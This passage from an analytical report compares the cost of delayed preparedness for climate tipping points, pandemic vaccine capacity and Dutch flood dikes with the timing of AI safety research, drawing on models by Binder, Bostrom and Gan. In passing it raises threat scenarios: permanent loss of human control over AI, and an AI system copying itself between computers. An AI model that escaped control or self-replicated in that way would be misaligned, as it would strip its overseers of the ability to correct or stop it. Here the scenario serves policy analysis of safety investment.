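| Straight line through all 58 pairs in the main analysis | 37% |
| Allowing for the target and for some countries starting on time | 41% |
| Also allowing for differences between models | 56% |
| Least strict targets only | 24% |

The Council adopted a figure of 41 percent. Delay is expensive partly because companies keep building power stations that they later have to replace early. It is most expensive when the target is strict. Hope (2014), in *Three White House charts showing why the world needs to take immediate*, puts the average cost increase at about 120 percent for a target of around 450 parts per million.

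The 41 percent average comes from the main analysis, which leaves out pairs in which delay raised costs by 400 percent or more and pairs in which a model could not reach the target at all. In one of the studies, a ten-year delay raised the cost of meeting a strict target by 50 to 700 percent, depending on the model, and a twenty-year delay put the target out of reach. The Council accepts that leaving out the impossible cases probably understates the cost of delay.

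The method applies to AI better than the number does. A planner can set the level of preparedness needed by a certain date and estimate how much more it would cost to reach it on time after a late start. In the software cost model COCOMO II, for example, shortening a schedule by a quarter increases the work by 43 percent. But the cases where the target cannot be met matter more for AI. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the threshold is 18 months away, the company may be unable to meet the target at any price, and an average over the feasible cases would leave out the worst outcome.

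### Pricing delay when the damage is uncertain

*Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) drops the fixed target and includes the damage. It treats carbon dioxide in the air as an asset that is expected to lose money, and prices it with the methods financial economists use for risky investments.

In one climate model, a single person stands for society and decides how far to cut emissions at six dates between 2015 and 2300. Between those dates, she gets news about how fragile the climate is, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The climate may also pass a tipping point, after which the damage is permanent. Bad news is worse when it comes late, because less can be done about it, so early cuts work as insurance.

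The model also uses separate numbers for dislike of risk and dislike of having more at one time than at another, which most climate models describe with a single number. Investors demand a much higher return on shares than on bonds, which suggests that they strongly dislike risk. In a standard model, raising the single number to reflect this also makes people reluctant to give up anything for descendants who will probably be richer, so the best carbon price today falls almost to zero. With separate numbers, a stronger dislike of risk raises the price.

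To find the cost of delay, Daniel and his co-authors forbid any emissions cuts in the first period. They then calculate how much more people would have to consume during that period to be as well off as if cuts had been allowed.

| Delay | Loss in each year of the delay, as a share of consumption | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Over 2% | $1 trillion |
| 5 years | 11% | $24 trillion |
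| 10 years | 23% | $100 trillion |
| 15 years | 36% | $220 trillion |

The last total is 36 percent of world household consumption over 15 years, using the paper's figure of $40 trillion a year. The total grows roughly with the square of the delay, because each extra year raises the annual loss and adds another year of losses.

Daniel and colleagues warn against using the carbon price to measure the cost of delay. In their model, the best price is lower after a period without emissions cuts than it would have been without the delay, because further cuts do less good. When an AI threshold is very close, the low cost of delaying a long project can mislead in the same way.

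These losses are far larger than the Council's. If cutting emissions cost a hypothetical 2 percent of output, a 41 percent increase in that cost would add about 0.8 of a percentage point, whereas the loss here is 23 percent of consumption. Much of the gap arises because the larger estimate includes damage, including catastrophes, and expresses centuries of losses as a payment over ten years.

The results also depend heavily on how likely and how bad a catastrophe is. The base case sets the key temperature for catastrophe at 6°C, a choice that Daniel and his co-authors call possibly arbitrary. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen, in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, dispute the finding that carbon prices should fall over time. They argue that damage grows with the economy, so the price should grow too, and that learning more about the damage only slows the rise. They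 still consider a carbon price essential. A successor model, *CO2 as a Risky Asset* (2024), keeps the original's branching structure but uses newer estimates of the cost of cutting emissions.

### When one's own actions set the hazard

The Council argues that an unknown tipping point calls for stricter climate policy now. If governments knew that disaster would follow once warming passed 3°C, they could let temperatures rise to just below that point and stop. But if 3°C is only the middle of a range of guesses, there is a large risk that they would pass the real tipping point before stopping.

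Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, work out what the best policy would be. As in an earlier model by Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel (1996), the planner learns from experience. A temperature that the world has already reached without tipping is safe, and only further warming is dangerous. If the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere in the unexplored range, then:

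Chance of tipping in the next step = size of the step ÷ unexplored range

Suppose the world has warmed by 1.5°C and the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Another 0.3°C of warming has a 10 percent chance of crossing it. If it doesn't, the next 0.3°C has an 11 percent chance, because the remaining range has shrunk to 2.7°C. There is no risk of crossing the tipping point while the temperature stays the same.

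Suppose each tenth of a degree of warming brings a benefit of 1, from cheap energy, and tipping costs 20. The first tenth has an expected cost of 20 × 0.1 ÷ 3, or 0.67, so it is worth taking. The planner should stop at 2.5°C, where the unexplored range is 2°C and the expected cost of another tenth reaches 1. If tipping costs 40, the first tenth has an expected cost of 1.33, and the planner should allow no more warming.

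Lemoine and Traeger's full model has the same structure. In a simplified form, the value of the world before tipping is:

V₀ = u + β × [(1 − h) × V₀(next) + h × V₁(next)]

Here u is the benefit people get now, β is the discount factor and h is the chance of tipping before the next period. V₀(next) is the value of the future if the world has not tipped by then, and V₁(next) is its value if it has. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide raises h, which matters more the further V₁ is below V₀. The extra tonne can also do a different amount of harm in a world that has tipped. Together these effects raise the best carbon tax by up to 45 percent in Lemoine and Traeger's main simulations and lower peak warming by up to half a degree. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), finds that the effect on the tax grows over time. The Council cites another model, with several unknown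 tipping points, in which the best carbon price more than doubles.

However, a possible disaster does not always call for more caution. Stephen Polasky and colleagues (2011) studied four cases in which a renewable resource, such as a fishery, might suddenly change for the worse.

| What happens | The chance is fixed | The chance rises as the stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| The fish disappear | Catch more now | Could go either way |
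| The fish survive but breed more slowly | No change | Catch less now |

The owner of a fishery has a reason to fish less if overfishing makes a collapse more likely, but leaving fish in the sea is a poor investment if the stock may collapse whatever anyone does. *Managing renewable resources facing the risk of regime shifts* (de Zeeuw and He, 2015) adds that people prefer a steady income, which can favor either more or less fishing. The paper finds that caution is always best if the risk of collapse depends strongly enough on the size of the stock.

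For AI, the answer depends on who is deciding. A company that trains a more capable model is moving into unexplored territory, and it can stop. A foundation or a small country usually can't change when the threshold arrives, so h is largely fixed for it, but it can raise V₁ by paying for safeguards that make crossing the threshold less harmful. Lemoine and Traeger call lowering the chance of the event "self-protection" and reducing the harm "self-insurance". Much safety investment is self-insurance, and it keeps its value even if nobody can slow AI down.

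The assumption that explored ground is safe is much weaker for AI, because people may notice only late that a model has crossed a threshold. One company's restraint also doesn't stop its competitors from exploring further.

### Waiting for cheaper technology

Most of the models behind these climate estimates already assume that clean technology will keep getting cheaper, the Council says in reply to the usual objection that a government can make the same cuts for less by waiting. The models' best plans start with mild measures and tighten them as technology improves, which is still usually cheaper than doing nothing at first and then cutting quickly.

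Waiting ten years would offset a 41 percent increase in cost only if it made the whole job about 29 percent cheaper than the models already assume. That 29 percent should include only savings that a government starting now would miss, since it could also buy the cheaper equipment later.

Waiting can also slow the technological progress that would make later emissions cuts cheaper. Companies have little reason to develop clean technology unless they expect to sell it, and many improvements come from experience in making the product. The Council points to the 1990 US limits on sulphur dioxide from power stations, which led to inventions that made compliance cheaper. In Daniel and his co-authors' base case, the cost of cutting emissions falls by 1.5 percent a year even if no one makes cuts, and it falls faster the more emissions have already been cut.

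Climate models that assume power stations can burn plants and bury the carbon often allow emissions cuts to start later. In a comparison of ten models, two of the three with this technology could still reach a strict target after a delay, while none of the seven without it could. But a government that waits for this reason is betting that the technology will work at a very large scale, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found only limited evidence that it will.

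### Pandemics: building vaccine capacity in advance

Vaccine factories are a closer parallel to safety investment, because they don't make a pandemic less likely and are useful only if they are ready when one comes. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) compares building them now with building them as fast as possible once a pandemic starts.

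Glennerster and her co-authors first estimate how often pandemics happen. Big ones are too rare to count over a short period, and medicine has changed too much for old frequencies to apply. They therefore follow earlier researchers in using records since 1600 to estimate how often an epidemic becomes a large one, but use only the most recent 20 years of data for the number of epidemics. They estimate that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 has about a 1 percent chance of happening each year.

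By one estimate, pandemics will cost the world an average of $712 billion a year in deaths, lost output and missed schooling. Deaths account for 73 percent of this, with each life valued at $1.3 million. The estimate excludes any pandemic deadlier than the highest estimate for the 1918 flu, and including those would more than double the figure.

The proposed programme would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to replace equipment, which wears out at 8 percent a year. Factories could then make enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's people within six months, about seven months sooner than if construction waited for the pandemic. The table gives expected values in today's money through the end of the next major pandemic.

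| | Build now | Wait for the pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Benefit | $785 billion | $246 billion | $539 billion |
| Net benefit | $735 billion | $231 billion | $504 billion |

Building now would cost less than $60 billion because drug companies would rent the factories between pandemics and the world would have less to build in a hurry later. If pandemics were half as likely as Glennerster and colleagues estimate, the gain from building now would fall to $293 billion. Waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were about 20 times rarer than estimated.

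The $504 billion is the gain from building ahead compared with never doing so, so it is much larger than the cost of waiting a year. The same inputs give a rough estimate of that cost. A pandemic at least half as deadly as Covid-19 has about a 1.5 percent chance of arriving within the year, in which case the programme would come too late. Discounting, net of economic growth, reduces the gain by another 2.3 percent. A year's delay therefore costs about 4 percent of $504 billion, or roughly $20 billion, which is a third of the price of the factories.

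That works out at $5 billion for three months. A three-month delay costs far more once a pandemic has begun. Glennerster et al. cite an estimate that having the capacity to vaccinate another 1.5 billion people a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion during Covid-19. Another estimate, for all the capacity available by April 2021, is $3 trillion. A government that judges the urgency of preparation by the cost of delay in a quiet year will badly underestimate the cost of the same delay in an emergency.

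The pandemic model is also relevant to the worry that early safeguards may be the wrong kind. About 70 percent of vaccine projects fail in trials, and nobody knows in advance which type will work against a new virus. The programme builds several types of factory anyway. Glennerster and her co-authors assume that only 30 percent of the capacity for a successful type could start making an approved vaccine immediately, and that another 40 percent could be converted within two to six months. If only 20 percent could start immediately, the gain would still be $425 billion. Waiting is better only if that share falls to about 1.2 percent.

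An AI funder can copy this approach by backing several kinds of safeguard and choosing staff and equipment that can switch between them. The case for doing so is weaker for AI in one respect, because vaccines have worked against many diseases, but nobody has shown that any existing safeguard would contain a system much more capable than today's.

Preparedness can also fade after the danger seems to have passed. At their peak, factories made 580 million doses of mRNA Covid-19 vaccine a month. At that rate, it would have taken more than a year and a half to cover 70 percent of the world. When demand fell, owners began to close some of the factories. A later paper by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, estimates the value of investing in vaccine research and development as well as in factories.

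### What a week was worth

In May 2020, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University simulated what would have happened if the same US Covid-19 restrictions had started earlier that spring. They estimated that starting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the roughly 65,000 deaths recorded by 3 May, and starting two weeks earlier about 54,000. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or 48 percent.

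A week matters so much because infections multiply. In the US simulations, each week of earlier action prevents more than half of the remaining deaths. A week would have mattered far less if cases had been rising slowly.

These figures probably overstate the lasting harm from the delay. The counts stop in May and at the end of the first wave, and some people whom earlier rules would have spared in the spring might still have caught the virus in the autumn, before vaccines were available. The simulations also assume that people would have obeyed the rules just as well a week earlier, when they had seen fewer deaths.

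For AI, how much a week's delay matters depends on what is growing. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 4 or 5 percent in a week, so delaying a two-year research programme by a week is rarely a disaster. A week's delay could matter enormously after an AI system had started copying itself from one computer to another. A government therefore needs people already in place with the authority to respond to such an event, even if it is in no hurry over other safety work.

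### Floods: how high to build

In February 1953, the sea broke through Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government asked a group of mathematicians how high the new dikes should be. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) finds the height that minimizes the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods.

Dutch engineers had found that each extra centimetre of water level was rarer than the last by a constant proportion. If a dike is X metres higher, the yearly chance of a flood falls from p₀ to p₀ × e^(−αX). Write V for the value of everything behind the dike, k for the cost of each extra metre, and r for the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth. In the simplest version, the best increase in height is:

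X = (1 ÷ α) × ln[α × p₀ × V ÷ (r × k)]

Van Dantzig's most cautious inputs are a flood chance of 0.38 percent a year, a cost of 42 million guilders a metre, 2 percent for r and 2.6 for α. He valued the goods at 10 billion guilders and doubled that to allow for lives and other losses. These inputs imply raising the dikes by 2.1 metres. Allowing for the land to sink by a metre a century increases this to about 2.5 metres, for a dike height of 6.73 metres. He thought it was too pessimistic to assume the worst about every input at once, and that a height of about 6 metres was reasonable.

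His formula assumes that the work starts now, but the cost of a year's delay can be calculated from the same inputs. The expected flood loss is 0.38 percent of 20 billion guilders, or 76 million. The extra 2.1 metres cost about 88 million, plus a fixed cost for starting the work. At an interest rate of 4 percent, waiting would save about 3.5 million guilders, plus interest on the fixed cost. On these cautious inputs, a year's delay costs almost as much as the extra height.

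One advantage of the formula is that large errors in its inputs change the answer very little. Each extra 27 centimetres of dike height halves the chance of a flood, so doubling the value of what the dike protects raises the best height by only 27 centimetres. AI planners disagree far more about how much damage a catastrophe would do, and a similar rule would make that disagreement less important. Such a rule would require evidence that each equal increase in safety spending cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, and nobody has that evidence.

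The flood data were also thin, because reliable records began only in 1888 and van Dantzig had to extend them to floods much higher than any on record. The worst floods tended to lie above the line fitted to ordinary ones. When his colleagues looked only at storms that had followed the most dangerous paths, halving the risk took 25 centimetres of extra dike height instead of 21, so making a dike a hundred times safer would take 1.66 metres instead of 1.4. An estimate based on ordinary AI incidents could be wrong for the same reason if the worst ones have different causes.

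Van Dantzig also saw that the loss would rise in proportion to the area flooded only up to a point. Beyond that point, the country would have too few resources left to recover the land, and the loss would jump. He could not say where the point was and left it out of the formula, but he hoped decision-makers would take such things into account.

### Floods: when to build

Later Dutch researchers also considered timing. Under Van Dantzig's plan, each renewal returns the dikes to the same flood probability. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006), Eijgenraam reports that economists were still using Van Dantzig's formula, but calls the solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. As a country gets richer, a flood with the same probability destroys more. According to CPB's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), the best policy under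 some conditions is to keep the expected yearly loss between two fixed limits.

If wealth grows by 2 percent a year, it doubles in 35 years, so the flood probability has to halve in that time. Van Dantzig thought the dikes were sinking relative to the sea by about 70 centimetres a century, so his plan would add about 25 centimetres every 35 years to compensate, while the newer rule would add about 50.

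*Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) lists closer attention to fixed costs among the main improvements in the later models. Bringing in machines and closing roads costs about the same whether a dike is raised a little or a lot, so it is better to build rarely and add more height each time. As a rough rule, the work should start when the loss it would prevent in a year exceeds the interest saved by waiting a year.

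Suppose that raising a dike costs 100 million guilders and removes nearly all the risk. At 4 percent interest, waiting a year saves 4 million in interest. If the expected loss is 2 million this year and rises by 3.8 percent a year because of economic growth and sinking land, the authorities should wait 19 years.

Eijgenraam, Brekelmans and colleagues (2017) developed the model further to set protection standards, and by then it had already affected a real decision. In 2008, a government committee had recommended making flood protection at least ten times as strict throughout the country. The researchers calculated that higher legal standards were worthwhile in only three regions, and estimated that acting on this saved about €7.8 billion. A good model of delay can therefore justify spending less, or later, as well as more.

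The same rule for when to start applies to AI safety investment, but mistakes in timing do more harm. In the dike example, an authority that is ten years late faces an expected loss of about 5.9 million guilders a year, against a saving of 4 million. If the expected loss from AI grew as fast as time horizons do, it would rise about tenfold in one year. AI safety planners also have to start earlier to allow for lead time, and they have no measure of rising danger as reliable as a tide record.

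### How the fields compare with AI

Protection that wears out quickly is worth less when it is built early. Suppose a threshold is five years away on average, with a constant hazard rate of 20 percent a year. If a safeguard decays at 8 percent a year, like the vaccine factories, an average of 71 percent of its original value is left when the threshold arrives (0.20 ÷ 0.28). If it loses half its value every year, only 22 percent is left. Some AI tests lose value about that fast: models solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier within 14 months. Trained staff, legal powers and access agreements should last longer, so they are better candidates for an early start.

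| | Climate | Pandemics | Floods | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Long temperature records, but no experience of the warming ahead | Hundreds of epidemics since 1600 | Dutch tide records since 1888 | A few years of test scores and incidents, and no catastrophe |
| Knowledge of the threshold | Scientists can name likely tipping points but not locate them | The chance of each level of severity is roughly known | Engineers know roughly what water level a dike can withstand | Companies define their own thresholds and may notice a crossing late |
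| Speed of onset | Mostly decades, with some faster shifts | Weeks | Hours for a storm, decades for the rise in risk | Disputed, from months to decades |
| Durability of the investment | Decades for power stations | Vaccine factories lose about 8% a year | Decades, with periodic raising | About a year for some tests, longer for staff and institutions |
| Chance to recover | Little once an ice sheet melts | Good for society after most pandemics, at a high cost in lives | Good in 1953, doubtful after a much larger flood | Possible after a partial loss of control, none after a complete one |

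## Whether safety work should wait for more capable AI

A company could leave much of its safety research to future AI models, which may work faster and will resemble the dangerous systems more closely than today's models do. This could save a lot, but the company's models would be less protected in the meantime.

### The case for waiting

If a stronger model can do a researcher's job for a small fraction of the price, money spent on researchers today buys less safety than it would later. Machine-checked software proofs show how quickly the cost of skilled work can fall. Such a proof establishes mathematically that a program has a certain property, and a simple program checks every step. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that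 Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anyone who had put off such proofs until 2026 could have saved years of expert work, but their software would have lacked proofs until then.

Some of the new proofs cover much less than the seL4 proof does, so the project does not amount to 123 times 20 person-years. For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

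The example applies best to safety work that a machine can check, such as proving that the software confining a model has no memory errors. Nobody can yet write down "this model has the aims its makers want" precisely enough to prove it, so people have to judge research on that question themselves. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Claude could write its proofs only because people had already built the proof checkers. A company that plans to hand safety research to AI later therefore has a reason to invest now in ways of checking that research.

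Today's research may also fail to apply to later systems, which is part of what Ord calls nearsightedness. This argument was stronger a few years ago. Amodei thinks researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, researchers already have much of what they stood to gain by waiting.

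### When holding AI back lowers total risk

In 2021, Damon Binder modelled how long to wait before launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but it leaves the world exposed to other disasters that a safe superintelligence could prevent. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Binder concluded that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard from those other disasters.

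Write p for the chance that a launch ends in disaster, s for the share of that risk that research removes each year, and m for the yearly risk from everything else. Waiting lowers total risk as long as:

s × p ÷ (1 − p) > m

Suppose the chance that a launch is unsafe, p, is 20 percent, research removes a tenth of it each year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 percent, a relative improvement of 2.5 percent, while adding 0.1 percent of background risk. The improvement shrinks as p falls. After about 30 years, when p is about 1 percent, it no longer outweighs the background risk of waiting another year.

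Neglecting safety research lowers s. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, then under the same rule the launch should wait until p reaches 9 percent, which takes about 80 years. If research achieves nothing, waiting only adds risk. A society that neglects safety research may therefore be right to accept a much more dangerous launch, because it has little to gain from waiting.

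### Fast to the capability, then a short pause

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive today. Their main background risk is ordinary death, which he puts at about 2.5 percent a year, based on an average remaining life of 40 years. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise average remaining life to about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then increase life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone were above 97 percent. If the technology raised remaining life only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

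These limits compare launching now with never launching. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long it is best to wait when safety research can lower the risk before launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
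| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the 10 percent row, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Binder's rule gives nearly the same figure if m is 2.5 percent. Counting only people alive today raises the acceptable risk from about 1 percent to about 19 percent if safety progresses at the same rate.

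Bostrom expects safety work to reduce risk much faster once the real system exists, because researchers can then examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent a year for the year after that, cutting it by almost half in 16 months. Before the system exists, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year, so the same reduction takes about 13 or 6 years.

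He therefore often recommends developing the system quickly and pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the starting risk is 20 percent, and research lowers it by 5 percent a year until then. If people could develop the system today instead, they should do so and launch it after a pause of 1.3 years. The launch would come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have arrived.

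This is the best argument for leaving safety research until late, but early research has value even in this case. Over the same five years, early research lowers the risk from 50 percent to 39 percent by the time the system arrives, and a pause of 1.3 years then lowers it to 20 percent. Without early research, the risk is 50 percent when the system arrives and 26 percent after the pause. Skipping the early work therefore adds 6 percentage points of risk if the pause happens and 11 if it does not.

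Bostrom also adds to the model safety tests that are run repeatedly once the system exists. In one scenario, they lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent by showing when a longer wait is worthwhile. In another, they allow a launch two years sooner with 1.5 percentage points more risk. Someone has to develop these tests, and the best time to use them is soon after the system arrives.

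On his premise, starting a pause unprepared would lead to many avoidable deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, so if a company spends the first six months of the pause assembling its research team, about 31 million people die in that time. On his assumptions, a successful launch six months earlier would have saved most of them.

The advice to hurry depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that anyone choosing a timeline should consider other factors. He notes that for someone who does count future generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

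### How much safety a stronger model needs

People in the field often use the term "safety tax" for the extra effort needed to make an AI system safe. Whether safety research can wait depends partly on how quickly this effort grows as AI improves. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the safety tax in two papers from November 2026.

Gan takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In an example given there, going from automated coding to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months at full speed, and humans have a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI during that time. Gan also assumes that the company gives half its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and that its total computing power doubles every six months.

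The danger has two parts. A model in use can cause a catastrophe in any month, so this risk grows with time. Training a stronger model is also dangerous in itself, and that risk depends on how far capability rises, however long it takes. With F for capability, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and S for the stock of safety knowledge:

Hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk of a model at that level and k is the risk per unit of progress, both before safety knowledge reduces them. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so more monthly risk accumulates while the total risk from the steps stays the same. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of risk by the same proportion and continues to reduce the risk from every later model.

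In the scenario, a month of safety research using the usual 5 percent of a company's computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Returns diminish quickly, so a company that gave safety research all its computing power, 20 times the usual share, would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

Gan then sets a limit of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The table, calculated from his equations, shows how many times safety research would have to halve the danger of running the latest model to stay within that limit. The last column shows how many halvings the company has achieved by then at the usual share.

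| Progress through the period | Month at full speed | Halvings needed | Halvings achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 12 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 15 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 17 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| End | 18 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

For a year the company seems to have more safety knowledge than it needs. Within the next six months it needs nearly six halvings but has about two. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, so it cannot wait for the shortage to appear before responding.

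The rise is steep because Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability range, which development at full speed crosses in only the last three months. He also assumes that the danger ends with the period, for example because a very capable AI that is still under control could help align its successors. If so, the effort needed rises to a peak and then falls, but the powerful AI researchers available after the peak come too late to help get past it.

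### Safety research paid for by customers

In Gan's paper on dividing computing power, a company can expand safety research by serving its customers less. Capability research keeps its half of the computing power, so models arrive on schedule. Customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over 18 months, or about two months of average service.

| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
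|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 15% throughout | 58% |
| 26% for the first 30% of progress, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51% |

The last three plans cost customers the same amount, and the company does best by doing most of the work early. If the original risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the best plan cuts it to 14 percent. In both cases the cumulative hazard falls by almost half.

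Early safety research protects against more of the remaining danger. It also takes less away from customers, because the company has less computing power to divert at that stage and its models are less useful. Later, the same share of computing power could run far more copies of a much better model.

Later research would be the better choice if its productivity rose enough. In Gan's main version, the company should raise safety's share relative to that of customers only if productivity grows by more than 5.5 percent a month. If productivity rises steadily with capability, a threefold increase over the whole period is never enough, and a somewhat larger one could be enough only while capability is growing fast. The software proofs suggest that gains of this size are possible for work that a machine can check.

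Gan's result also depends on the assumption that the rate of learning follows safety's share of computing power, not the amount it receives. Under this assumption, a 5 percent share produces no more learning per month at the end than at the start, even though it is eight times as much computing power. If learning also grew with the amount, one reason for starting early would disappear, but early research would still protect against more of the danger.

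Under the same equations, if the company gives safety research no computing power for the first 12 months and then returns to 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 90 percent, or from 25 to about 38 percent in the milder case. These estimates allow for some progress during the delay, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning comes from staff studying the models in use, which needs no dedicated computing power.

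To catch up, the company has to give safety research 45 percent of its computing power for the last six months. That is as much as all its customers normally get. If stronger AI has made research three times as productive by then, 14 percent is enough. In both cases, the company ends up with as much knowledge as if it had never stopped, but it has less protection in the meantime.

The company can take some of the computing power from capability research rather than from customers, which delays later models and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Each percentage point moved this way delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months. Gan finds that capability research is the better source when it uses more than 64 percent of computing power. By his reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, though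 that figure includes free users and internal use. In the model, when slowing capability research is worthwhile, it is usually best to do so early in the period.

### Whether to learn first or later

Gan's paper on risk limits and deadlines asks when a company should stop capability research and learn. The gain in safety from a short pause is roughly:

Value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from the company's current model. At the start, a month at the usual safety share is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.12 of cumulative hazard. The value turns negative after about 16 months, because by then the current model is very dangerous and less hazard remains to prevent.

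Gan then compares start dates for a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety. He accounts for the two main arguments for waiting, that later research may be more productive and that early knowledge may lose value as models change.

| Productivity of research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk, pausing at the start | Fall in risk, pausing in the best month |
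|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting for better research makes a real difference only if both arguments hold, and even then choosing the right start date adds just 3 points. Researchers can learn more from a later pause, but it does nothing to reduce the danger before the pause begins.

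The AI Futures Project disagrees because it thinks extra time is most valuable late in the period, when moving too fast is riskier and smarter AI can help with alignment. Bostrom's windfall supports the same view. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous a powerful model is while people study it. Bostrom assumes the company pauses before full deployment and mostly treats the pause as no more dangerous than usual. In Gan's scenario, simply holding the final model for a month carries a risk of about 45 percent.

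A late pause is a much better idea if the company can keep the model contained. Containment takes security and monitoring, and RAND expects protection against the most capable attackers to take several years to build. People who want to do most of the alignment research late still have to fund security and monitoring early.

Gan's policy of learning first goes furthest in the other direction. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance capability. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development path with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. It gives the remaining 87.5 percent to safety research and finishes after 30 months.

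This policy keeps the monthly danger under Gan's limit as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he estimates. The total chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if his estimate is correct and 8 percent if research is only 69 percent as productive. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as he estimates, no policy can meet both the limit and a 12-month cap on delay.

Customers get nothing until the company finishes, so they lose all the value of the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. A company that is sure research is as productive as Gan estimates can learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power. This loses 4.1 percent of the five-year value and leaves a risk of 8 percent.

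### How much the figures can bear

The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain and offers its numbers as examples. Gan takes its judgment that good regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treats that regulation as a one-year pause at the start, and calculates how productive research would have to be to reduce the risk by that much. Gan's figure of 8.3 percent a month therefore depends on both an illustrative judgment and Gan's interpretation of it.

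Many people also put the starting risk far below 75 percent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. His customer-funded plan still cuts those estimates by about half, to between 2.6 and 5.3 percent, but the reduction in percentage points is much smaller and therefore justifies a smaller sacrifice.

The assumption that danger ends after the 18 months is just as important. In one version where the danger continues, a plan that gives safety research about 15 percent of computing power throughout the period still ends in catastrophe more than 99 percent of the time. The results on timing are more reliable than the estimated levels of risk, because continuing danger makes an early start less urgent but does not reverse the advice.

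### Using the time that pacing buys

Two proposals from 2026 would slow AI development so that safety work can keep up. In August, the AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government.

| Option | Example | What regulators need |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | Very little preparation |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside the companies |
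| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old | Auditors who can recognise AI research |
| Risk limit | 1% per company per month | Independent assessors who can estimate the risk |

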